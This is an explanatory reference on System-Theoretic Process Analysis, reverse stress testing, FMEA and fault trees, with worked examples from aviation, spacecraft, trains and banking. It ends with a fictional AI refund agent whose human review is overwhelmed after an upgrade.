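# System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for AI systems and the organisations that run them

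## What are loss-first analysis, STPA and reverse stress testing?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. An analyst first lists the outcomes that the people concerned refuse to accept, such as a death or a leak of patient records, and then works back to the decisions, missing information and mistaken beliefs that could cause them. The method comes from safety engineering, where engineers use it on systems such as aircraft, power plants and medical devices. It is based on a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the main practical guide is the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018).

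"Loss-first analysis" is a general name for any method that starts with a loss and then looks for its causes. The more familiar approach is to list the parts of a system and ask what would happen if each one broke. STPA is a loss-first method. So are reverse stress testing, which bank supervisors require and which starts with the failure of the bank, and fault trees, which engineers draw starting from the accident. These methods differ mainly in the kinds of cause the analyst looks for.

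### Losses, hazards and failures

A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders regard as unacceptable. Besides death and injury, Leveson and Thomas count property damage, pollution, a failed mission, a ruined reputation and leaked information. Managers, regulators or customers decide which losses to include. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) listed both the patient's death or serious injury and unrelieved pain as losses for a pain pump that hospital patients operate themselves. If only death and injury were listed, a pump that never delivered any opioid would count as safe.

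A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions in its environment, will lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills people depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers may be unable to control. They do control the release, so the release is the hazard. "Aircraft closer together than the minimum separation" is also a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" is not, even though flying can end in a crash, because aircraft have to fly. "Brake failure" is a cause rather than a hazard, and an analyst who lists causes at this stage can easily overlook others.

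The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. A *sociotechnical system* is one in which people, organisations and technology together produce the outcome, such as a hospital ward with its pumps, nurses, pharmacy and staffing rules.

A *component failure* occurs when a part, program or person does not do what its specification requires. An *interaction failure* is a loss that arises from how the parts work together, even though each part meets its specification. Leveson and Thomas give a harmless example from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved with the cars' engines off, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars. Nobody could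 drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on the specification. If the rental company's requirements had included "must tolerate transport by ferry", the same behaviour would have made the device a faulty component. Several disputes about STPA arise because omitting a requirement can turn a component failure into an interaction failure in this way.

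### Reverse stress testing in banks

In an ordinary stress test, a bank picks a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates what would happen to its finances. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 discredited many of these tests. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which national supervisors agree common standards, reviewed them during the crisis. Its *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) reports that the scenarios banks had labelled "severe" typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings, and that boards and senior managers often regarded extreme scenarios as implausible. Many banks also tested each business line separately. In some cases, retail lenders were cutting their exposure to American subprime mortgages while traders remained too optimistic about securities backed by the same loans.

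The industry reached a similar verdict. In CRMPG III's *Containing Systemic Risk* (2008), senior financiers led by executives of Goldman Sachs and HSBC admitted that as late as the summer of 2007 almost none of them would have imagined the losses to come. A year later, write-offs and loss provisions were approaching $500 billion. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, suspected that incentives had also played a part. According to the news report *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the FSA thought managers might have prepared only for moderate shocks because they expected public authorities to step in during severe ones.

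In a *reverse stress test*, a bank starts from a known outcome, such as insolvency, illiquidity or a breach of its capital requirements, and asks what events could lead there. This prevents it from choosing a comfortable scenario. The current definition, in the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), is almost the same as the one from 2009. The Committee's original example was a bank with large holdings of complex credit products. It could have asked what would cause widespread losses on them, then checked whether its hedges would still work if nobody was buying and the firms on the other side of the hedges were also in trouble.

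British regulators turned the idea into a detailed procedure. Firms had to identify events that would make their business model "unviable", as the PRA Rulebook puts it. The requirement took effect on 14 December 2010 for banks, building societies and insurers, and on 28 March 2011 for investment firms. The Financial Services Authority answered firms' questions about how to meet it in *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011).

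A firm begins by defining its own failure. The FSA focused on the point when the market loses confidence in the firm and counterparties stop dealing with it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which now supervises British banks, kept this test. The PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2023) warns that this point may come well before the money runs out. The firm then collects a wide range of scenarios covering three to five years, some slow and some as sudden as the discovery of a large internal fraud. It keeps only the plausible ones that would make it fail even after managers had taken every action open to them. The FSA accepted a ranking of scenarios and did not ask for probabilities. Finally, the firm looks for ways to strengthen its defences against the scenarios that remain.

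Banks can use reverse stress testing to examine scenarios in which no part of the system breaks. The Basel Committee wanted the tests to "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks", and the FSA accepted scenarios in which a firm takes too little risk and loses its business to competitors. But it is easy to start from a list of known dangers. In its updated statement of July 2026, which has yet to take effect, the PRA expects firms to take into account "at least" each source of risk they have already identified, and suggests the failure of a major counterparty as a scenario. A team short of time could consider only the risks it has already identified.

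This reference uses *component-based reverse stress test* to mean any reverse stress test whose candidate causes are failures of, or shocks to, components on a list. The label is our own and does not come from bank regulation. For an AI product, the list might include the model, its data feed, the cloud provider and the staff who review the output. The analysts would fix the loss and ask which of these, failing alone or in combination, would be enough to cause it. The Basel Committee asks banks to go further than this, so a weakness of the component-based version is not necessarily a weakness of reverse stress testing in general.

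### FMEA and fault trees

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system. The analyst lists the components, or the steps of a process, writes down each way they can fail, and traces the effects of each failure. For example, a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and each of these gets its own row in a table. Engineers may also estimate how likely each failure is and combine the estimates into a reliability figure for the whole system. FMEA covers individual parts thoroughly and helps people decide where a spare pump or a better seal is worth the money. But it normally considers one failure at a time, so analysts can easily miss combinations of failures.

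Fault tree analysis (FTA) begins with the accident. The analyst writes it at the top of the page and breaks it down into the events that would suffice to cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. Take a pressure tank that bursts when corrosion has weakened the metal and the pressure inside is high enough. "Tank ruptures" stands above an AND gate, with "metal weakened" and "pressure sufficient" below it, and the analyst goes on to break down "metal weakened" into corrosion and the moisture that caused it. With probabilities at the bottom of the tree, simple arithmetic gives a probability for the top. For two events *A* and *B* under an AND gate,

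$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A),$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of *B* given that *A* has happened. If the events are independent, this reduces to $P(A)\,P(B)$.

Independence is a strong assumption, and one of Leveson and Thomas's examples shows how it can go wrong. An aircraft had a system of fans and valves to clear smoke if a lithium-ion battery malfunctioned. In an incident in 2013 the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system, so the valves could not move and the smoke was not cleared properly. An engineer who multiplied the chance of a battery fault by the chance of a valve fault would have got a reassuringly tiny number, when in fact the first event brought the second with it. A careful analyst can put the shared power supply into the tree, but has to know about it first. (The manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10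 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.)

Fault trees start from the loss, as STPA does, so direction alone does not set STPA apart. Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA and describe the older methods as rivals, say the difference is that both FMEA and fault trees divide a system into parts, study each part separately, and combine the results. This works for finding the weight of an aircraft, but it works for safety only if the components behave the same way alone as they do together, no feedback loops connect them, and an analyst can examine their interactions in pairs. Leveson and Thomas accept that older electromechanical machinery came close enough to meeting these conditions. They argue that systems full of software and people do not, and that neither software nor people fail at random in the way the methods' probability calculations require.

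### STAMP and the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's alternative is the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). It treats safety as an *emergent property*, meaning a property of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact. Safe separation, for example, is a property of all the aircraft together, not of any single one. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, they might all try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon, which would be unsafe even if every aircraft worked perfectly. Air traffic control prevents this by imposing constraints on all of them.

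In STAMP, air traffic control is a *controller*, meaning a person, team, program or AI model that makes decisions and acts to constrain something else. Its instructions to pilots are *control actions*, and the information it gets from radar and radio is *feedback*. The controller uses this feedback to form a belief about where the aircraft are, called its *process model*, which may be wrong. In Thomas's summary of the theory, accidents are "caused by inadequate control". Control can become inadequate because the radar breaks, an instruction arrives too late or the controller's belief is out of date. Leveson and Thomas also include social forms of control, such as regulation, insurance, workplace culture and the incentives that an organisation gives its staff.

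A case from the University of Graz, which Leveson and Thomas also describe, shows how this changes a diagnosis. The pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The cause was missing feedback. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots could not feel that they had stopped and went on braking harder and longer. The remedy was a change to the software, whereas someone looking at components would have bought stronger pedals or disciplined the pilots.

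STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. STPA is the method built on it for finding dangers in advance. It has four steps. The analyst identifies losses and hazards, draws a diagram of the controllers, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out why those actions might occur.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, in December 1999 is a standard illustration of the theory. In Leveson and Thomas's account, engines slowed the craft during its descent, and the software on board had to shut them down as soon as it landed, to avoid damage. Very sensitive sensors in the landing legs supplied the signal. The same sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, while the craft was still in the air. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage.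 The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. It registered a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. (The lander sent no data during its descent, so any account of its last moments is a reconstruction.)

In STAMP's terms, the controller was the software, the control action was the engine shutdown, and the feedback was the leg signal. The process model was wrong because it showed the lander as landed while it was still falling. The sensors were as sensitive as their designers intended, the legs unfolded, and the software met its written requirements. Starting the software early was reasonable if one considered only the processor.

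Leveson and Thomas's conclusion that methods based on decomposition cannot identify causes like these seems too strong. An engineer filling in an FMEA could well write "false signal" in the row for the leg sensor and trace its effects to the engines, and a fault tree can include a box marked "software shuts down engines too early". It is more defensible to say that these methods are less likely to prompt engineers to look for such causes. An engineer who asks how a sensor can fail may pass over noise that everybody expects, because nobody regards it as a failure. Asking when an engine shutdown would be dangerous, and what could make the software order one at that moment, gives the engineer a reason to look at every signal that feeds the decision. Whether the prompting makes a difference in practice is an empirical question.

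### Why AI deployments raise the question

An AI model is one component of a deployment, which also includes the people who act on its answers, the managers who set their targets, and the supplier who updates the model. Much of the testing that developers do covers only the model, measuring how often its answers are right. Suppose a hospital buys a model that flags patients who are likely to get worse, and the model is as accurate on the wards as it was in testing. Because it has the alerts, the hospital reduces the number of nurses on night rounds. The alerts appear on a screen at the nurses' station, where the remaining nurses seldom are at night. A patient deteriorates, the model raises the alert on time, and nobody sees it until morning. The staffing manager and the supplier had both kept to the contract, but the manager was relying on the alerts to make up for having fewer nurses, while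 the supplier was relying on nurses to see the alerts.

A component-based reverse stress test of this hospital would identify a model that goes offline, a drop in its accuracy, or a nurse who ignores an alert, but the patient could die without any of these happening. An analyst using STPA would start with the death and ask who is responsible for preventing it and what they need to know to do so. Those questions might lead the analyst to the empty nurses' station.

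Machine learning also makes it harder to say what a component failure is. A valve has a specification, and the lander's software had one too, though an incomplete one. But a trained model gets most of its behaviour from data, and its developers never write down what it should do in each case. When it gives the kind of bad answer that its training data made likely, it has behaved as trained, so engineers can reasonably disagree about whether anything in it has failed.

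## How is an STPA carried out, step by step?

To carry out an STPA, engineers need to agree only on when a component's behaviour would be dangerous, not on whether the component has failed. Most of the rules for the four steps come from the 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas, which uses an airliner's automatic braking system as its running example. The order of the steps is not strict, and a team that finds a dangerous command late in the work may go back to correct its list of hazards.

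### Step 1: losses, boundary, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas suggest that a team list its stakeholders, ask what each values, and turn each value into a loss. Passengers value their lives and an airline also values usable aircraft, so the list might begin with "loss of life or injury" (L-1) and "damage to the aircraft" (L-2). A loss must not name a component or a cause such as human error. The team records any loss it leaves out on purpose. Everything later in the analysis traces back to this list, so a team that forgets a loss will probably also miss the scenarios that lead only to that loss.

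The team then draws the system boundary and names the hazards inside it. A hazard consists of the system, the condition to prevent, and the losses it can lead to, as in "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground [L-1, L-2]". Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are hard to spot in a long list. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because a phrase like "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" doesn't specify which condition to prevent.

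On large projects, the team may split a hazard into sub-hazards by asking what must be controlled to prevent it. For an aircraft on the ground, that means deceleration, acceleration and steering. Sub-hazards then include insufficient deceleration on landing, and deceleration during take-off after V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the take-off.

Inverting a hazard gives a *safety constraint*. Constraints differ in how far things have already gone wrong when they apply:

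- **Do not enter the hazard.** Aircraft must keep the minimum separation.
- **Detect the hazard and leave it.** If aircraft come closer than the minimum, someone or something must detect this and act to prevent a collision.
- **Recover after a loss.** If aircraft collide, rescuers must reach the survivors within a set time.

Leveson and Thomas give standard wordings for avoiding a hazard and for dealing with one that has occurred. Their tutorial doesn't treat recovery as a separate level, although the phrase "prevent or minimize a loss" could be read to include it. Recovery deserves its own line because the people who deal with the aftermath of a loss are often not those who were supposed to prevent it, and they may work outside the boundary the team has drawn.

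At this stage, a constraint should leave the solution open. A team that writes "Install a collision avoidance system" this early may overlook a better solution.

### Step 2: the control structure

The *control structure* is a diagram of the controllers, their control actions and their feedback, arranged by authority. Controllers with more authority stand higher. Arrows that point down are control actions, and arrows that point up are feedback. For the brakes, a simplified version has three controllers, one above the other:

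| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Flight crew | Instructions and clearances | Radar positions, radio reports |
| Flight crew | Brake control unit | Arm, set or switch off automatic braking | Fault indications |
| Brake control unit | Wheel brakes | Brake | Wheel speed, weight on the wheels |

Besides its process model, every controller has a *control algorithm*, the rule it uses to choose a control action, such as "if the aircraft has landed and the crew has armed automatic braking, brake". A person's control algorithm consists of training, procedures and experience. It helps to distinguish the process model from the control algorithm because better feedback can correct a wrong process model but not a bad control algorithm, which needs a new rule.

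If the system does not exist yet, the team can derive the diagram. They assign each controller its responsibilities and work out which control actions it needs to fulfil them. They then ask what information the controller needs to choose well among those actions, and which feedback would provide it. For example, the brake control unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so its process model must show whether the aircraft is skidding, and wheel speeds can supply that information. The team can use the same questions to check an existing system. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a flaw, such as a person who receives warnings but has no power to act on them, or two controllers who can give the same equipment conflicting orders.

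The diagram shows functions and leaves out physical parts. An arrow from a remote pilot to a drone means only that the pilot can send it flight commands. A command might pass through a console, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite, but at first the diagram shows none of these. Similarly, an arrow's label should name the information sent, such as "wheel speed", and not the cable that carries it. Leaving out physical parts lets a team begin before anyone has chosen the hardware, and lets one diagram include people, software and whole departments. However, the diagram does not normally show which parts sit next to each other. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not capture how a fire would spread, so an engineer concerned about a hot battery beside a fuel line needs another drawing.

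A control arrow does not mean that every instruction will be obeyed. Pilots generally have to follow air traffic control's instructions, but they may refuse one to keep the flight safe. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but has no authority over it, so the declaration is not a control action. Beginners sometimes struggle with these distinctions, though Leveson and Thomas think mistakes here usually do little damage. An analyst who mislabels a control action as feedback will miss it in step 3, but will still consider in step 4 what happens when that feedback is late or missing.

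### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The team now takes each control action in the diagram and asks when it would lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe behaviour to consider:

| Type | Example for automatic braking |
|---|---|
| Withheld | It does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it |
| Given | It brakes during a normal take-off |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts to brake too late after touchdown |
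| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

Commands of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking too weakly or on one side only, belong under "given". Duration matters only for actions that continue over time. If the design has separate commands to start and stop braking, then braking for too short a time counts as a stop command sent too early.

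Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". A controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its length. Early applications of STPA had no category for actions applied too long. Thomas added them in 2011, after a more systematic search found some. Even a complete set of types does not produce a complete list of dangerous situations, because the team still has to think of them.

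An *unsafe control action* (UCA) has five parts:

| Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | provides | the brake command | during a normal take-off | [deceleration after V1] |

The context is essential because no engineer would have designed in a command that was dangerous in every context. Beginners often write the outcome instead, as in "provides the brake command resulting in a collision", but a designer can't tell from this when to forbid the command. They may also write down a mistaken belief, as in "brakes when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The context has to describe the true state of the world, and the reason for the controller's mistake belongs in step 4.

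Unsafe control actions (UCAs) by people are written in the same form, for example "the crew does not switch off the brake control unit when the brakes behave abnormally". If the team finds a dangerous command that doesn't lead to any hazard on its list, the list is probably missing one. Inverting a UCA gives a constraint on a particular controller, such as "automatic braking must not engage during a normal take-off".

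### Context tables

With $A$ control actions and four types, a team has $4A$ cells to fill, which sounds manageable. But the answer in each cell depends on the context. If $k$ variables describe the situation, and variable $i$ can take $n_i$ values, a full search has to cover

$$4A \times n_1 \times n_2 \times \cdots \times n_k$$

cells. The doors of a train show how quickly this grows. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* use five variables for the command to open them: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is aligned with a platform, whether something obstructs the doorway, and whether the doors are already open. With two values each, that makes 32 contexts. Two commands, open and close, then need 256 cells instead of 8, and a sixth variable would double the number again.

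John Thomas developed *context tables* to make this search systematic. The analyst takes their variables from the hazards. For example, a proton therapy machine treats tumours with a beam, and one hazard is that the beam hits a prohibited area of the patient. This gives two variables, the area the beam is about to hit and the area it must avoid. The first depends on where the treatment table stands and how the patient lies on it, so these become variables for lower-level controllers.

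Each row of the table is then one combination of values. For each row the analyst decides whether giving the command, or withholding it, would lead to a hazard on the list, and merges rows where a variable makes no difference. Suppose the hazards for the train are that the doors close on someone, that they open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and that people cannot get out in an emergency. With three variables, the eight contexts for the open command shrink to five rows:

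| Train | Emergency | Position | Is opening hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | At platform | No | No |

When there is a fire on a moving train, opening the doors and keeping them shut are both hazardous, because passengers could fall out if the doors open and are trapped if they don't. The table shows this conflict but cannot resolve it. The designers might let passengers escape into the next carriage while the train brakes to a stop, a solution outside the door controller.

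The bottom row contains a mistake. If the doors have closed on somebody at a platform, failing to reopen them is hazardous. The table omits this case because it has no variable for an obstruction, and nothing in the table shows that a variable is missing, because every row has an answer. With a context table, the analyst looks for the right variables instead of searching loosely for dangerous situations. A colleague can review this more easily, but it still depends on what the analyst knows.

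The tables also help the team make vague entries specific. For example, "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early" can become "the robotic arm captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on", which an engineer can turn into a software rule. The tables also provide an early check on the design, because any variable that determines whether a command is dangerous must appear in the process model of whoever gives the command. If the door controller can't tell whether the train is at a platform, the team has found missing feedback before step 4.

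### Step 4: loss scenarios

A *loss scenario* explains why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would fail to take effect. The handbook offers long lists of possible causes for both, but practitioners found them hard to work through methodically. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes the complaint that "the scenario process feels ad-hoc" in comparison with the fixed form for UCAs. His answer is to sort scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop things go wrong. Here are examples for an aircraft that has landed and does not slow down:

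| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe decision despite correct feedback | The brake control unit receives the touchdown signal but assumes that an earlier brake command is still working |
| 2. Unsafe decision due to bad feedback | The wheels slide on a wet runway and turn too slowly for the unit to register a landing |
| 3. Correct action that does not arrive | The unit sends the brake command, but a wiring error keeps it from the brakes |
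| 4. Correct action that arrives but does not work | The brakes engage, but the aircraft slides on the wet runway |

The wet runway appears twice because water can prevent both the decision to brake and the braking itself. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors instead of writing scenarios. A list with "wet runway" on it would not show both effects, so an engineer might improve the touchdown signal and overlook the braking.

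For classes 3 and 4, the analyst assumes that the controller acted correctly and asks how the hazard could arise anyway. This is simple when the controller should have given a command, but less obvious when it should have given none. The analyst then asks how the equipment could behave as if it had received the command. Another controller may have sent one, or an old command may have arrived late.

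In Thomas's method, the analyst writes one general scenario for each class, looks for solutions, and then adds detail. An earlier version of the slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), calls for the detail only if no solution has been found. For example, if a mechanical lock would rule out a general scenario, the analyst does not need to list the specific ways it could occur.

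The simplest way to add detail is to ask people who know the system what could cause the scenario, first if something has failed and then if nothing has. Thomas reports that in one real project the experts took less than 15 minutes to answer. Assuming that nothing has failed can quickly narrow the search. For example, if a touchdown sensor on the Mars Polar Lander signals a landing in mid-air and is working to specification, something must be shaking the leg, so the analysts can then ask what could shake it.

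Projects that need more rigour use a general model of a controller. The analyst checks the controller's responsibilities, control algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs and operating mode, and any other inputs that might override the correct one. To limit this work, the analysis of a class 1 scenario stops at the edge of the controller. If a false input contributed, its origin belongs to class 2.

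Thomas lists 14 trials of this approach since 2016, in fields including nuclear power, aviation, cars and software, and reports that it found overlooked scenarios in every one. He devised the approach, and many of the trials were MIT theses or projects in which he took part. A second look at a system may also find something new whatever the method, so it is hard to tell how much the four classes contributed. Thomas says the approach takes longer to teach, and he is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out.

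### Traceability, worst cases and judgement

In a finished analysis, every requirement can be traced to a loss. Suppose the team requires automatic braking to recognise a landing on a wet runway, because in one scenario the wheels slide and the system does not detect touchdown. That scenario explains a UCA, the failure to brake after landing. The UCA leads to insufficient deceleration, which is part of the hazard that the aircraft comes too close to other objects, and that hazard can end in deaths. This chain shows which loss is at stake if a manager wants to drop the requirement to save money, and which parts of the analysis to redo if the design changes. It does not show how likely the scenario is, or whether the requirement is enough to prevent it.

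The definitions of a hazard and of a UCA both refer to a *worst-case environment*, so the analyst must list any control action that could lead to a hazard under the worst conditions. If automatic braking engages early in a take-off, the pilots may notice at once and switch it off before any harm is done. The analyst still lists the action, because the pilots might be slow, or the aircraft might have just passed V1 with a strong wind behind it. A UCA also stays on the list when there is a safeguard against it, so the analyst includes the failure of automatic braking after landing even if the crew can brake by hand. Leveson and Thomas argue that the safeguard may not work when needed, and that nobody would deliberately design the automatic system to misbehave just because a backup exists.

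This is a sensible rule for finding requirements because it stops a team from assuming that problems won't happen. But the team also ends up listing remote dangers alongside likely ones, and the four steps give no way to tell them apart beyond ranking the losses.

Leveson and Thomas do not limit how bad the worst case may be, and with enough imagination almost any state could lead to a loss. The list of hazards stays short because a hazard must be a state the system never needs to enter, though analysts can sometimes disagree about whether it needs to enter a state. Analysts also have to judge how much detail to put in the control structure and when a scenario is finished. Leveson and Thomas consider a scenario that ends with "the touchdown signal did not arrive" incomplete, because nobody can prevent this without knowing why it happened. But an analyst can ask "why?" again after every answer,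 so they have to decide where to stop.

### From the Handbook to SAE J3307

The handbook offers definitions, sentence forms and tips against common mistakes as advice, whereas a contract or a regulator can make a standard mandatory. The first standard for STPA is SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), usually known by its number, J3307. SAE International is an engineering association that publishes technical standards, many of them for cars and aircraft. The 42-page document defines the terminology, the steps, the flow of activities and the results that a team must deliver. It also covers systems other than physical machines, such as Google Maps, where the controlled process is a map that consists purely of data.

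Mark Vernacchia, a former General Motors engineer, chaired the task force that wrote the STPA standard J3307. According to *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025), J3307 divides each of the four steps into sub-steps and gives the objectives, general activities and required deliverables for each. The team must document every deliverable. The standard also covers management support, the choice of participants, the facilitator who guides them, and a written plan for the analysis. Under the standard, practitioners should keep up with improvements to the method, and Vernacchia gives Thomas's new approach to scenarios as an example.

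J3307 covers what a team must do. A companion document, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (J3187, 2023), advises on how to do it. The split was partly accidental. According to Vernacchia's *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (2025), the task force started J3187 in 2018 believing it was writing a standard, without knowing how SAE distinguishes a standard from a recommended practice. It published J3187 as a recommended practice, then started again on J3307. When a committee member argued that J3307 should be a recommended practice too, the task force replied that it had modelled the document on SAE's existing standard for FMEA.

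The task force drew its members from companies and agencies such as General Motors, Boeing, Google and the US Federal Aviation Administration. About 95% of them practised STPA and the rest were familiar with it. J3307 is therefore a useful record of what experienced users agree on, but not an independent assessment of whether the method works.

SAE International also presents J3307 as a way to show that a team has carried out an "effective" STPA. That seems optimistic if the evidence is mainly a set of required documents. The documents can show that the team completed each step, but a team could fill in every table without thinking of the person in the train doorway.

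## What do STPA and a component-based reverse stress test each find in the same AI deployment?

The following example applies STPA and a component-based reverse stress test to the same fictional system. All the numbers are made up.

In this example, an online shop lets an AI agent decide customers' refund claims and pay the ones it approves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions a similar real agent, which handles customer service at the broadcaster SiriusXM and has the authority to give refunds.

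The shop's agent pays 200 refunds an hour and gets 1.25% of them wrong, at an average cost of 300 euros each. A second program, the filter, flags 5% of all refunds as suspicious. One in five flagged refunds is wrong, and the filter misses a fifth of all wrong refunds. A human reviewer can check 30 flagged refunds an hour and recognises every wrong one. A payment hold delays each flagged refund for one hour, then releases it unless the reviewer has rejected it. The shop accepted these error rates when it bought the system, so an agent that gets 1.25% of refunds wrong is working to specification.

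After an upgrade, the agent takes over refunds from the shop's branches in other countries, and the volume rises from 200 to 2,000 an hour. Every error rate stays the same. The loss the shop wants to prevent is money paid out wrongly.

### Searching the components

For the component-based reverse stress test, the shop's analyst lists four components and one main way for each to fail:

| Component | Failure |
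|---|---|
| Agent (*A*) | Pays a refund that the shop does not owe |
| Filter (*F*) | Does not flag it |
| Reviewer (*R*) | Checks it and lets it pass |
| Payment hold (*H*) | Releases it at once, or despite a rejection |

A wrong refund goes out if the agent gets it wrong and at least one of the safeguards fails:

$$\text{loss} = A \text{ and } (F \text{ or } R \text{ or } H)$$

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's guide to fault trees, calls the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause a loss *minimal cut sets*. There are three here: agent and filter, agent and reviewer, and agent and hold. The four failures can occur in 15 combinations, counting each failure alone, and every combination that causes the loss includes at least one of these three pairs.

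The list is useful. The combination of agent and filter already costs the shop 150 euros an hour, because at 200 refunds an hour the filter misses one wrong refund every two hours. The analyst would also want to know whether the two programs tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The shop can't use that figure to work out how often both programs will be wrong about the same refund, but it is a good reason not to treat their errors as independent, and a reason to build the filter on a different model from the agent.

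After the upgrade, the analyst repeats the search. The components, the ways they can fail and their failure rates are unchanged, so the search finds the same three combinations. The cost of the refunds that the filter misses rises tenfold with the volume, to 1,500 euros an hour. The list contains no sign that the safeguards themselves have become weaker.

But they have. The filter now flags 100 refunds an hour instead of 10, and the reviewer can still check only 30. The other 70 go out when their hour is up. Over an eight-hour shift that makes 560 unreviewed refunds, of which 112 are wrong:

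$$(2000 \times 0.05 - 30) \times 8 \times 0.2 \times 300 = 33{,}600 \text{ euros}$$

(The last of them go out in the hour after the reviewer has gone home. The sum leaves out the refunds that the filter misses.)

No component has failed. The agent and the filter have kept to their error rates, the reviewer has checked 30 refunds an hour without a mistake, and the hold has released payments after an hour, as its designers intended. Before the upgrade, a wrong refund could go out only if a safeguard also failed, but now most of the wrong refunds that the filter catches go out anyway.

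### Filling in the 20 cells

An analyst using STPA starts with the same loss. The hazard is that the system is about to release a refund the shop does not owe. In the worst case, the customer spends the money and the shop never gets it back.

The control structure has four controllers. The agent pays, the filter puts refunds on hold, and the reviewer rejects them. Above them is an operations manager, who can pause the agent and who approves upgrades. The manager receives a daily report with the number of refunds, the agent's error rate and the number of rejections. Five control actions and four types of unsafe behaviour give 20 cells:

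| Control action | Withheld | Given | At the wrong time | For the wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay (agent) | – | For a refund the shop does not owe | Before the returned goods arrive | n/a |
| Hold (filter) | For a wrong refund | For correct refunds, when the reviewer already has too many | After the money has gone | Ends before the reviewer has decided |
| Reject (reviewer) | For a wrong refund | – | After the hour is up | n/a |
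| Pause the agent (manager) | While flagged refunds go out unreviewed | – | After many have gone out | Ends before the reviewer has caught up |
| Approve the upgrade (manager) | – | When the reviewer cannot keep up with the new volume | Before extra reviewers start work | n/a |

Three cells do not apply, because paying, rejecting and approving have no duration. Four contain a dash because the action, or its absence, would not lead to this loss. The remaining 13 contain unsafe control actions. Several correspond to failures on the component list, such as a filter that does not hold a wrong refund. Others have no counterpart there, and two of these are worth developing into scenarios.

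### "Reject comes too late"

A reviewer who makes no mistakes can still reject a wrong refund after the money has gone, because of the backlog. Suppose each check takes two minutes, the clock on each refund keeps running during the check, and the reviewer takes the oldest refund first, which seems fair. At 100 flagged refunds an hour, the reviewer falls further behind with every case. After about 84 minutes, the oldest refund on the screen always has less than two minutes left, so every rejection from then on comes too late.

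The first calculation assumed that all of the reviewer's 30 decisions an hour arrive in time. If the decisions start arriving too late after 84 minutes, the reviewer deals with only 42 of the day's 800 flagged refunds before they go out, and the loss rises to about 45,000 euros. The reviewer may not notice that the rejections have stopped working if the screen shows "rejected" whether or not the payment has already left. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers often assume their earlier commands took effect, especially when no feedback shows whether they did.

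The scenario leads to three constraints:

- The clock on a refund must stop while the reviewer is checking it.
- If a rejection comes too late to stop a payment, the reviewer must find out.
- A flagged refund must not go out until someone has decided on it.

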